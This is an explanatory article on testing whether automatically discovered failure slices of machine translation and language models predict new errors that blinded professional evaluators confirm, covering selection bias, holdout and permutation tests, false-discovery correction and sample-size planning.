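# Do automatically discovered failure slices predict new errors that professional evaluators confirm?

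## Failure slices, challenge sets and the question of prediction

A failure slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which a machine-learning model supposedly errs more often than on other inputs. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that proposes such groups from a model's inputs, outputs and recorded errors. Each proposed slice implies that the model is also more likely to err on new inputs of the same kind. Even if the recorded errors were real, professional evaluators such as translators may not confirm this prediction when they judge the new outputs.

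Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, built a program that searches about 3,200 topics for the ones that current machine translation systems handle worst. Three systems translated short English passages into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. An automatic judge (a metric or language model that scores outputs in place of a human) rated the quality of each translation from 0 to 100, and a topic's difficulty is 100 minus its average score. The second and third hardest topics were both from property law. "Leasehold Estates", which covers kinds of tenancy, had a difficulty of 29.6, and "Future Interests", which covers rights to property that take effect later, had a difficulty of 29.5. News passages from a standard 2024 test set had a difficulty of 6.4.

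A team that maintains one of these systems could respond to the list by spending money on legal training data or warning users against translating leases, but either would be a waste if the finding is a fluke. In the finding's favor, a second, unrelated metric also rated the topics as harder as the search went on, and some of the published mistakes are glaring. One Chinese translation rendered "battery", the legal term for unlawful physical contact, as an electrical battery. But every score in the ranking came from a machine, and a difficulty of 29.6 is an average deduction of points, not a 29.6 percent chance of an error.

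### Hit rate and lift

Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines a slice as a set of data samples that share a characteristic, and underperformance as results on the slice that are significantly worse than the model's results overall. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formalizes underperformance by requiring the model's average loss on the slice to exceed its average loss over the whole population by more than a chosen threshold. Under the same definition, a slice should also be as coherent as possible, where coherence is the degree to which its examples share one property that a person can name.

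Testing a slice requires two separate sets of examples. The discovery data are the examples whose recorded errors led the method to the slice. Fresh examples are inputs that fit the slice's description but were not used to find it. The hit rate is the share of fresh examples on which evaluators confirm an error.

Suppose the tool flags leasehold law as a failure slice because the automatic judge found serious errors in the translations of 15 out of 25 sentences, or 60 percent. The team then collects 200 new sentences about leases, and professional translators confirm a serious error in 70 of the translations, a hit rate of 35 percent. To interpret that rate, the team needs the same translators to judge a comparison group of inputs from outside the slice. The lift is the error rate inside the slice minus the rate in the comparison group. If the translators confirm serious errors in 40 of 200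 comparison sentences, or 20 percent, the lift is 15 percentage points. If they confirm serious errors in 68, the lift is 1 point, and the system translates sentences about leases about as well as other sentences.

The lift depends on the comparison group. Suppose the 20 percent came from news articles and other legal texts fail 32 percent of the time. Then the lift over other legal texts is only 3 points, and the tool has found a weakness in legal language generally, not just in leases.

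Many definitions in the literature compare the slice with the whole dataset, slice included. This shrinks the difference in error rates, trivially for narrow slices and considerably for broad ones. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, the overall error rate is p times the rate inside the slice plus (1 − p) times the rate outside. The gap between the slice and the whole is therefore (1 − p) times the lift (the rate inside minus the rate outside). For a slice that holds a tenth of the data, a lift of 15 points appears as a gap of 13.5.

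### How tools find slices

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early slice-finding methods often relied on metadata, the labels already attached to each example. Those methods could find that a model does badly on long sentences only if somebody had recorded sentence length. Newer methods avoid this limitation and fall roughly into four families.

One family of methods clusters examples by content and error together. These methods convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and then search for regions where errors are dense. A person usually has to inspect each cluster and say what its examples have in common, though some methods, such as Domino, also generate a description.

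Other methods start from an existing benchmark and sort its questions by the skill they test. In *EvalTree*, for example, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the language model GPT-4o mini scored 75.1 percent on questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1 percent on geometry questions that require trigonometry, a difference that the benchmark's overall score does not show.

The property-law finding comes from a third approach, which searches a space of topics for low scores. Xu and colleagues had a language model split five broad subjects, including law and business, into ever narrower topics. At each step, their search either samples a new topic or draws another passage from the topic with the worst average so far, up to a cap. It gets close to the hardest topics after about 4,500 draws, fewer than two per topic. Resampling the worst topics also corrects first scores that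 were bad by chance. After 6,000 draws, the search's estimate of difficulty for its chosen topics matched their separately measured difficulty, while a search that drew at random still overstated the difficulty of its picks by about 19 points.

The remaining family of methods generates new difficult inputs. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MT-breaker, in which a language model receives an ordinary sentence and its machine translation, then rewrites the sentence to make it harder to translate. The model does this for about ten rounds, and the program keeps the version whose translation scored worst. For example, a remark about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes". The method copies the way people search for weaknesses in translation systems. Zouhar and colleagues watched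 and interviewed seven translation practitioners during such searches, and six of them, on finding a small error, kept editing the same input to provoke a bigger one.

These families differ in where a slice's description comes from, which affects how the slice can be tested. A topic search uses the topic's name as the description before it draws any passages, while a clustering method gets its description afterwards. MT-breaker produces hard sentences with no stated common property, so someone must supply one before "new inputs of the same kind" means anything. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats discovery methods in general as possible sources of candidates, provided that the step that proposes a slice stays separate from the step that validates it.

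### From a flagged group to an expert verdict

Testing whether a discovered slice predicts new errors takes four steps. A tool flags a group of examples, a person or program describes the group in words, the team gathers new examples that fit the description, and experts judge the model's outputs on those examples and on a comparison group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the description is needed with the example of a company that runs a discovery algorithm on dashboard photographs. The algorithm returns groups of photographs, which the company cannot act on without a description of what they have in common. If the description is "the model misses stop signs in snow", the company can collect more winter photographs or delay a launch in cold regions. If the description is false, that effort is wasted and may even make the model worse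 on other groups.

No published study appears to combine automatic slice discovery, fresh examples and evaluation by professionals who do not know which inputs came from the slice. Research on machine translation comes closest. Xu and colleagues assess the flagged group and its description, but use only automatic judges. Johnson and colleagues start with flagged images, obtain written descriptions of them and test another sample of matching images, but they judge the results by the dataset's existing labels.

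People conflate three questions when they discuss such results: whether the flagged outputs are wrong, whether the description is right, and whether new inputs that fit the description fail more often than other inputs.

The easiest question to settle is whether the flagged outputs are wrong. A Chinese-speaking lawyer could check the "battery" example in a minute. Such checks measure the judge's precision, the share of its reported errors that humans confirm. They don't give an error rate for the topic, because a list of reported failures leaves out the passages that the system translated well. Even if a team confirmed every error on the list, it wouldn't know how well the system would translate the next lease.

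The description can be wrong even when every flagged error is genuine. The program took its legal passages from web search results, in extracts of 20 to 40 words, and many of the published ones are definitions. One explains how jails differ from prisons, and the Czech translation used the same word for both. Another defines "removal", the transfer of a case from a state court to a federal one, and the German translation used the word for deportation. Perhaps the systems have trouble with everyday words used in a technical sense, or with sentences that contrast two near-synonyms. Either explanation fits these mistakes at least as well as "law" does, but they lead to different predictions for new text. A real tenancy agreement seldom defines a tenancy, so a system that mistranslates definitions might translate the agreement without much difficulty.

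A description can fit every flagged example and still predict new errors poorly. Johnson and colleagues point out that discovery algorithms favour subsets with many errors, and so may select the failures from a group and leave out the successes. For example, a slice might contain twenty photographs of stop signs in snow, all missed by the model. But if the dataset holds another three hundred snowy stop signs and the model found nearly all of them, snow is not the problem. Checking this requires comparing the model's error rate on snowy photographs, chosen without regard to its errors, with its error rate on photographs without snow.

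### Why translation teams build challenge sets

In *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 machine-learning practitioners at Apple about how they decide which model failures deserve attention. The practitioners receive reports of single failures from users, colleagues and the press. Any statistical model will make some isolated mistakes, so they first want to know whether a reported failure is systematic. One interviewee described the usual method as "collecting more similar data" and checking whether the model keeps failing. The result is a challenge set, a collection of test inputs chosen or written to provoke a suspected kind of failure. The practitioners' own names for these sets included "stress tests" and "aggressor sets".

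Deciding what counts as similar is the hard part. One interviewee suspected that the length of a man's beard affected an image model, but the dataset recorded only whether he had one, so its labels could not be used to group images by beard length.

Translation adds another difficulty because developers mostly cannot read their own systems' output. Robertson and colleagues built a tool, also called Angler, to help such developers decide which challenge sets to send to professional translators, and tried it with seven people who work on translation at Apple. All seven knew a little Spanish, but in most cases too little to check an English–Spanish translation. They relied on proxies they knew were unreliable, such as ChrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference translation. When the researchers offered them an imaginary budget of 2,000 sentences for professional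 evaluation, most would not commit to numbers without more information or better sets.

Angler builds challenge sets in two ways, and only one suits a test of prediction. Some sets collect translations that break a simple rule, such as those in which a number differs from the number in the source. Because every translation in such a set broke the rule, the set can't be used to measure how often the system garbles numbers; that would require all the sentences containing numbers. Other sets collect user requests on topics that the training data cover thinly. Angler selects these requests without regard to translation quality, so the error rate that professional evaluators found in them would be informative. Robertson and colleagues did not formally evaluate either kind of set. They acknowledge that the sets contain perfect translations and that it is unclear whether sentences with similar meanings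 are similarly hard to translate. As future work, they suggest giving practitioners a real budget and having professional translators check whether the chosen sets expose new failures.

### What professional evaluators add

Professionals can read the output, which most developers cannot. How they compare with crowd workers is less obvious. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that professional and crowd ratings ranked translation systems in substantially different orders and that, in another dataset, expert and crowd scores were almost uncorrelated.

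Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared how many errors different annotators found in English–Russian translations. The standard annotation from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had found 0.65 errors per segment, at a median of 34 seconds each. Under the same protocol, in-house evaluators with good English but no required training in translation found 3.34, in about two and a half minutes. Professional translators, who used a more detailed protocol, found 4.66 in 6.31 minutes. Most of the additional errors the professionals found were small, and the averages for major errors were almost equal, 1.74 against 1.68. If careful readers find four or five errors in an average segment, a test that counts any error as a hit may give every topic a high hit rate and a lift near zero, because the rate can hardly go any higher.

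Professionals don't agree with each other all that well either. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, collected three independent expert annotations of each translation and found that one expert marked only 46.8 percent of the errors that another had marked. GEMBA-MQM, a widely used automatic judge, recovered 24.6 percent. The best new set-up, which merges reports from three language models, recovered 60.3 percent with about the same precision as a human expert, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. On this language pair, then, machines can spot errors at least as well as professionals.

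The better reason to bring in professionals is that the search has not been tuned to their mistakes. Xu and colleagues ran a search guided only by the metric MetricX. Between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, difficulty rose from 17.3 to 20.1 as measured by MetricX but fell from 6.47 to 5.74 according to the other judge. The search was finding texts that MetricX scored badly, whether or not the translations had got any worse. A translator who took no part in the search will also miss some errors, but the search could not have selected for the passages where that happens.

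## Why an error rate measured during discovery overstates the true one

Chance alone can produce a convincing failure slice, even when every recorded error is genuine. Suppose a tool divides a translation system's results into 200 candidate slices of 20 sentences each, and the system's true error rate is 20 percent on every kind of sentence. The average slice then contains 4 errors, but the counts vary, and any one slice has a 1 percent chance of containing 9 or more. About two of the 200 slices should have that many, and the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. The worst-looking slice, which the tool reports, usually has 9 or 10 errors, a rate of 45 or 50 percent. When the team collects fresh sentences of the same kind, the system errs on about 20 percent of them, so the rate measured during discovery was 25 or 30 points too high.

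Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A measurement chosen for being extreme is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Each of the 200 error rates is a fair estimate of its slice's true rate, but the highest of them tends to be too high. The same effect explains why Xu and colleagues' random search overstated the difficulty of the topics it chose.

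The size of the overstatement depends on how many examples each slice holds and how many slices the tool compares. The table shows the median measured error rate of the worst-looking slice when every slice has a true error rate of 20 percent and no slices overlap.

| Examples per slice | 10 candidates | 200 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 26% | 31% | 36% |
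| 500 | 23% | 25% | 27% |

Making the slices five times larger reduces the overstatement more than cutting the list of candidates from 200 to 10. Long lists are also hard to avoid. Thirty yes/no properties, combined up to three at a time, define 34,280 slices. These overlap heavily, so they behave like a smaller number of independent slices.

In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) warned that a search for the worst slices would turn up small, noisy ones. Their tool, Slice Finder, can filter its results with a statistical test, but they assumed that their examples of interpretable slices were significant. In census data on 30,000 people, two of the top five slices from their decision-tree search held 7 and 5 people, and the slice of 5 had the largest effect of the five slices.

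Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) are less worried, arguing in *SliceLine* that a large minimum slice size, a short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. Their tool, also called SliceLine, searches all combinations of properties and ranks them by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalizes small size. By default, a slice must hold at least 32 examples or 1 percent of the data, whichever is larger. With 50,000 examples the minimum is 500, and the table supports their argument. With 3,000 examples the minimum is only 32, and the worst of 10,000 independent slices of that size would typically show an error rate of 50 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. A short list doesn't prevent this, because the slices whose error rates are most inflated by chance rank at the top.

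### When some slices really are worse

In practice, true error rates differ between slices, so a high measured rate usually reflects both a higher true rate and sampling luck. Suppose the true rates vary around 20 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a slice of 20 examples has a measured rate of 45 percent, its expected true rate is about 26 percent. With 200 examples, the expected true rate is about 39 percent. The best estimate lies a fraction V / (V + S) of the way from the average to the measured rate, where V is the variance of the true rates and S is the variance due to sampling. That fraction is about a quarter for 20 examples and three quarters for 200.

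Estimates of this kind borrow information from the other slices. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies the idea to demographic groups. It fits one model across all the groups instead of computing each group's result separately, and reports reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25 people.

Companies have the same problem when they test several versions of a web page and launch the winner. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the bias in the winner's measured result from regret, the loss from failing to pick the version that is truly best. The distinction also applies to slices, because a tool may correctly find a system's weakest subject and still overstate how weak it is. No correction was best in all of their simulations. The raw estimate did best when the true differences were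 large. When the differences were small or zero, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own value. This method picks a winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

### Holding data back

The simplest remedy is to keep some results out of the search. The team randomly splits its recorded results into discovery data and holdout data, runs the tool on the discovery data, and writes down a description of each slice. Once the descriptions are written, the team applies them to the holdout data and computes the lift there. The chance errors that led the tool to select a slice are all in the discovery data, so they cannot inflate the holdout lift. The holdout data work for this only once, because a team that looks at the holdout results, rewords a description and tries again is using those data for discovery.

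In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reported patterns are false without such a check. They had language models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the visual patterns that an image generator can mirror correctly. Then they tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For existing methods, which rely on the language model's own judgment, the estimated share of false patterns ranged from about 40 to 95 percent. When the researchers reserved half the queries for testing the proposed patterns on new outputs, and corrected for the number of patterns tested, the false share fell to around their target of 10 percent, but they made 36 percent fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries.

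Holding out data leaves less for discovery. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, a 2011 comparison of three ways to filter patterns found by search, recommends against holdout and ranks it last for power to detect real patterns, behind permutation tests and direct corrections for the number of tests. But both alternatives require a record of what the search considered. That record is available when a program checks a fixed list of properties. When a person or a language model reads the errors and then thinks of a description, there is no list of the descriptions they would have tried had the errors been different. A study that sends new outputs to professional evaluators has to collect fresh examples anyway, so it gets most of the benefit of a holdout without giving up discovery data.

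### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how large a lift would arise if errors had nothing to do with the slice. The analyst computes the slice's lift, then shuffles the "error" and "correct" marks among all the examples without changing which examples are in the slice. This keeps the slice's size and the total number of errors the same but breaks any link between the slice and the errors. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, recomputing the lift each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in b of w shuffles, the p-value is (b + 1) / (w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula and gives the conditions under which it holds.

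According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages leave out the added 1 and can return a p-value of exactly zero, which would pass any correction for multiple tests. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value from 999 shuffles is 0.001.

Testing only the reported slice in this way repeats the original mistake, because it ignores the other 199 slices the tool examined. In the opening example, a slice with 9 errors would get a p-value of about 0.01. To account for the search, the analyst records the largest lift among all 200 slices after each shuffle and compares the reported slice's lift with those maximums. Nearly nine in ten shuffles would produce a slice at least as bad, so the p-value would be close to 0.9.

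### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests of harmless slices at the usual threshold of 0.05 have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. It guards against even a single false alarm but misses many real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of false findings among everything reported. They had in mind screening problems, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory stage that follows. For discovered slices, professional evaluation is that confirmatory stage, and it is expensive.

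Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m candidates, including the unpromising ones.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest with (i / m) × q, where q is the tolerated false share.
4. Find the largest i that meets its limit, and report that candidate and all those with smaller p-values.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a heart-attack trial that made 15 comparisons. With q at 0.05, the fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, is below its limit of 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013, and no larger p-value meets its own limit. The procedure therefore reports four findings, including a reduction in deaths. Bonferroni's single limit of 0.0033 allows only three findings and excludes the reduction in deaths.

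With 200 slices of 20 examples and a known background error rate of 20 percent, a single bad slice needs a p-value below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which takes at least 12 errors out of 20. A slice with 10 errors has a p-value of 0.0026 and would fail on its own, but eleven such slices would all pass, because chance is unlikely to produce so many.

The original guarantee assumes that m is known and that the tests are independent, but tests on overlapping slices are not independent. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses a variant built on e-values, which suits a search that keeps proposing new hypotheses. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the expected payout is at most a dollar. E-values from successive batches of new queries can be multiplied, so a search can add evidence on a promising hypothesis without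 invalidating the test. DISCO sets the final threshold by the number of hypotheses it actually tested rather than a maximum fixed beforehand, so it recovers more true patterns.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help if the p-values themselves are wrong. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that carefully tracked its false-discovery budget but got its p-values from a t-test across cross-validation folds, which exaggerated significance by orders of magnitude. The pipeline reported three discoveries, but none was significant in permutation tests on separate held-out data, where the p-values ranged from 0.13 to 1.

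A correction also cannot fix a wrong description. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that a high error rate may come from sloppy grouping, and instead tests whether errors become more likely as examples fit the description more closely. This is a useful extra check, but a trend found in the discovery data is subject to the same selection effect as an error rate.

### Janus: shuffled properties and a holdout check

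*Measurement Under Selection* combines several of these remedies in a procedure called Janus. The analyst starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether the input is long, and computes the lift for each. Janus then makes decoys by shuffling a real property's yes/no labels across the examples. Each decoy covers as many examples as the original property, but at random, so the decoys' lifts indicate what chance can produce.

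The decoys set the threshold. Let L be the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. For a threshold t, let R be the number of real properties whose lift is at least t in either direction, and D the number of decoys that do as well. About (L / K) × D real properties should reach t by luck, so the estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) × D / max(1, R).

Janus uses the lowest threshold t at which the estimated false share is no more than 10 percent. If 4 of 200 decoys and 5 of 10 real properties reach 30 points, about 0.2 of the real properties would be expected to reach it by chance. The estimated false share is then 0.2 out of 5, or 4 percent, so 30 points is an acceptable threshold. Janus then tests each property that reaches the threshold on the holdout data, where the lift must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

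The audit examined Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. It tested named slices on held-out examples with a comparison group, but a program, rather than professional evaluators, scored the model's responses against known answers.

One set was a controlled task of 160 questions, split evenly into discovery and holdout data. The model had to find a renewal code in tables of staff and projects. In the harder version, it had to look up a project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one error, it gave the vendor's identifier as the answer, as if it had stopped after the first lookup. Janus tested ten properties and confirmed six patterns. Five were higher error rates on questions with the long chain of lookups, alone or combined with another difficulty, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The sixth was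 a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 different random splits, the long-chain pattern was confirmed every time, but the weakest of the six was confirmed in only 132.

Janus confirmed no patterns on either public benchmark. One was a sample of 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with 7 properties. The other was 115 of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents, with 41 properties. Standard permutation tests with corrections for multiple testing, followed by the same holdout check, also confirmed no patterns on these benchmarks, but confirmed between two and six on the controlled task.

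SliceLine returned high-error groups on all three sets. Their error rates were 88 to 95 percent on the controlled task (36 percent overall), 55 to 57 percent on MuSiQue (44 percent overall) and 85 to 93 percent on LongBench v2 (51 percent overall). The benchmark slices remain unconfirmed, but the audit doesn't show that they were flukes, because SliceLine searched combinations of properties that Janus never tested. One of these combinations, made up of three conditions, defines the LongBench v2 group with 93 percent errors.

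A variant of the audit shows the selection effect more clearly. Of 34 LongBench properties, 20 showed a difference in error rate of at least 10 points in the discovery data, but only one of them beat a strict decoy threshold. Questions whose text was dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, with an exact permutation p-value of 0.008, which rises to 0.28 after Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 34 candidates. On the holdout data the difference was 5 points. The average difference also shrank for real patterns, from 46 to 34 points among the six that passed the decoy threshold on the controlled task.

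### False reports and missed patterns

To measure false reports, the researchers ran Janus on 50,000 datasets made by shuffling the errors on LongBench v2 so that no real pattern remained.

| Decoys | Audits with any false discovery | Audits with a false pattern after holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 (the main audit) | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
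| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

When there are no real patterns, every discovery is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10 percent setting should keep the middle column at 10 percent or less if its assumptions hold. Janus needed about 1,000 decoys to reach that level. In the simulations, it made false reports more often than Benjamini–Hochberg did, by a margin that depended on the number of decoys. This happens because Janus's formula estimates a false share of zero when no decoy reaches the threshold (D = 0), which is the same mistake as reporting a p-value of zero. With 41 real properties and 100 decoys, all equally meaningless, a real property would have the largest difference about 29 percent of the time, and Janus would report it.

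At these sample sizes, Janus is far more likely to miss a real pattern than to confirm a false one. In another set of simulations, the researchers planted one real pattern that covered about half the examples, with a 40 percent error rate outside it, and counted how often Janus confirmed it. When the true error rates inside and outside the pattern differed by 15 points, Janus confirmed the pattern in 8.7 percent of audits the size of the controlled one, 9.7 percent of those the size of the MuSiQue audit and 3.8 percent of those the size of the LongBench v2 audit. The confirmation rate reached about 80 percent only when the difference was 36 to 37 points in the first two configurations and 46 to 47 points in the LongBench v2 one.

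A pattern may therefore exist even if the audit did not confirm it. If MuSiQue contained a single pattern as strong as the 15-point lift in the earlier leasehold example, an audit of this size would miss it about nine times in ten. An empty result is nearly as likely with such a pattern as without one, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the pattern exists. It is evidence against differences of 40 points or more in the seven properties tested.

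Most of the loss happens before the holdout check. With 75 holdout examples, half of them in the slice, a true difference of 15 points would meet the 10-point minimum about two times in three, so the decoy threshold must stop most of these patterns. Narrow slices pass the holdout check less often, because the standard error of the difference rises from 11 points to 19 if only a tenth of the examples have the property.

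More data would make confirmation more likely for a true difference of 15 points, but passing the holdout minimum 80 percent of the time would take about 280 holdout examples. That estimate does not account for the decoy threshold or an expert study. For a true difference of 5 points, more data makes confirmation less likely, because the measured difference tends to get closer to 5 and the rule requires 10.

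## How to design a re-evaluation by professional evaluators

Suppose the leasehold slice has held up on holdout data, but only an automatic judge has marked the errors. To find out whether professional translators confirm the lift on new sentences, the team can follow eight steps:

1. Freeze the written description of the slice and the version of the translation system.
2. Decide what counts as an error and how large a lift counts as success.
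3. Draw fresh examples by a rule that ignores the system's output.
4. Draw a comparison group matched on length and domain, and another group chosen by a simple baseline method.
5. Mix all the items and hide which group each came from.
6. Collect at least two independent judgments of every translation.
7. Have another expert settle the disagreements that affect the result.
8. Report the lift at each level of severity.

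### Decisions to make before collecting data

"Leasehold law" is too vague to freeze as a description, because it covers both web definitions of a tenancy and tenancy agreements. "Sentences from residential tenancy agreements that state a duty of the landlord or the tenant" is much better. To check a description, two people who haven't seen any translations can each mark which of the same 50 candidate sentences fit it. If they often disagree, the team should reword the description before drawing fresh examples.

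Freezing the system matters because companies update hosted models. If the developer fixed the problem after discovery, the lift will be near zero even though the slice was real. All groups should go through the same version of the system with the same settings.

A sensible default is to count a translation as a hit if it has at least one major error (one that changes the meaning or makes the text hard to understand). The size of lift that counts as success depends on what the team would do with the result. If legal training data is worth buying only for a lift above 5 points, then success means the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the lift is above 5 points. The team should also write down what would count against the slice, such as an interval entirely below 5 points.

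Nobody should look at the results until all the planned judgments are in. A team that stops when the lift looks large enough selects a moment when chance has inflated it, much as a discovery tool selects slices where chance has inflated the error rate. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free platform for translation evaluation that shows results only when the organizer explicitly asks for them, to discourage mid-campaign decisions.

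### Fresh examples and comparison groups

Evaluators could select sentences without using the system's output by taking 150 tenancy agreements published after the discovery run and picking one qualifying sentence at random from each. Every selected sentence stays in the sample, including those the system translates perfectly. The usual ways to spoil the sample are dropping sentences that look too easy, using the automatic judge to select sentences, or having someone who can see the translations decide which sentences fit the slice description.

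Passages in the slice and the comparison sample have to match in length because longer passages offer more chances for error. If each sentence independently has a 20 percent chance of a major error, a three-sentence passage has a 49 percent chance of containing at least one. A slice of three-sentence passages would then show an error rate 29 points higher than a sample of single sentences, even if its sentences were no harder to translate.

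The comparison group's domain also affects the lift. In the earlier example, the lift fell from 15 points over news to 3 over other legal texts, so a claim about leases in particular needs other legal texts in the comparison group. But matching can also hide a real effect. If leases are hard because they are full of technical terms, texts with equally many technical terms will contain errors just as often, and the lift will vanish even though the description does predict errors.

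The baseline group shows whether the discovery tool was worth running. For this group, the team might use a few lines of code to select legal sentences of the same length that contain the rarest words. If translators find major errors in 35 percent of those too, the slice is real but the tool did no better than a word-frequency list.

### How many items to judge

For two groups of equal size with true error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed in each is roughly

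n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 35 and 20 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 items per group. Using 200 per group, as in the earlier example, would raise the power to 93 percent.

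More demanding questions need far more items.

| Error rate in slice | Error rate in comparison group | Aim | Items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | Show that the lift is above zero | 135 |
| 35% | 20% | Show that the lift is above 5 points | 305 |
| 35% | 32% | Show that the lift is above zero | 3,900 |

Few teams would pay experts to judge 3,900 leases and 3,900 other legal texts. With 135 items in each group, the confidence interval around a 3-point lift would run from about −8 to 14 points. A study of ordinary size can therefore distinguish leases from news, but probably not from other contracts.

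These numbers assume that items are independent, but sentences from the same document tend to succeed or fail together because they share vocabulary and style. If the team takes m sentences from each document and their outcomes have a correlation of r, it needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many items. With five sentences per document and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 190 items instead of 135. Taking one sentence per document avoids the problem, though evaluators should still see the surrounding text.

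Evaluators create a similar dependence because some are stricter than others. If a strict translator judges most of the leases, their strictness inflates the lift. Zouhar and Kocmi note that assigning items at random balances strictness only on average. Giving each translator the same mix of leases, comparison sentences and baseline sentences is safer.

Three groups of 135 items with two judgments each make 810 judgments. These would take under 8 hours at the standard WMT pace of 34 seconds each, but 85 hours at the 6.31 minutes each that Popov and colleagues' professionals took. Second judgments make each verdict more reliable but don't add items, so they can't replace a larger sample.

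### MQM and ESA

Translation research has two established protocols for recording errors. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an expert marks the words that contain each error, picks a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels the error as major or minor. Each major error usually adds 5 points to the translation's score, each minor punctuation error 0.1, and each other minor error 1, so a higher score means a worse translation.

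*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA as a cheaper alternative to MQM. The evaluator marks errors as major or minor without choosing a category, then rates the whole segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). Marking the errors first is meant to inform the rating. On English–German translations, annotators typically took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the two protocols reproduced the ranking of systems from an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation equally well. Kocmi and colleagues also object that MQM scores grow with the length of the text. If a passage with two major errors appears twice in a row, its penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse.

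MQM and ESA both record major errors, so either can be used to calculate the hit rate. MQM's error categories also help to test the slice's description. For example, if the team thinks the system translates legal terms in their everyday sense, the extra errors in leases should be mistranslations rather than clumsy grammar. ESA costs less per item, so the same budget covers more items, and the team can still have someone classify the major errors afterwards.

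The latest WMT evaluation also used ESA. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items and labelled 49.1 percent of the errors major. That averages 2.7 major errors per item, so "at least one major error" may be too easy to satisfy unless the items are short. Popov and colleagues use a finer severity scale, from 1 to 5. Their translators found only 0.75 errors per segment at level 5, which covers errors that severely affect meaning or readability. A small pilot on comparison sentences, kept out of the main test, would show which severity level leaves room for the error rate to rise.

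The choice of evaluators may matter more than the choice of protocol. Kocmi and colleagues had two groups evaluate the same translations with ESA. The bilingual annotators marked 0.45 errors per segment, while the translators marked 1.00. Popov and colleagues recruited 13 professional translators through editing tests that required fact-checking, followed by interviews and training. For leases, the tests should include legal terms, because a translator who doesn't know the legal meaning of "battery" can't catch a mistranslation of it.

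Professional evaluators also need checking during the work. A few deliberately damaged translations, spread evenly over the groups, show who isn't reading closely. Kocmi and colleagues made such items by replacing parts of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words in 76 percent of cases and ESA annotators in only 56 percent, although the ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86 percent of the time.

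### Hiding where the items came from

Evaluators should see the source text, its context and the translation, but not the slice's name, the item's group or the automatic judge's verdict. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes similar blinding for a different task, labelling utterances. The researchers used particular labels to select cases on which language models disagreed, then pooled and shuffled the cases and hid those labels from the experts.

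Translators can still recognize a lease, but mixing in other legal texts makes it harder for them to guess which kind of document the study targets. The instructions shouldn't mention leases. At the end, the team can ask the translators what they think the study was about.

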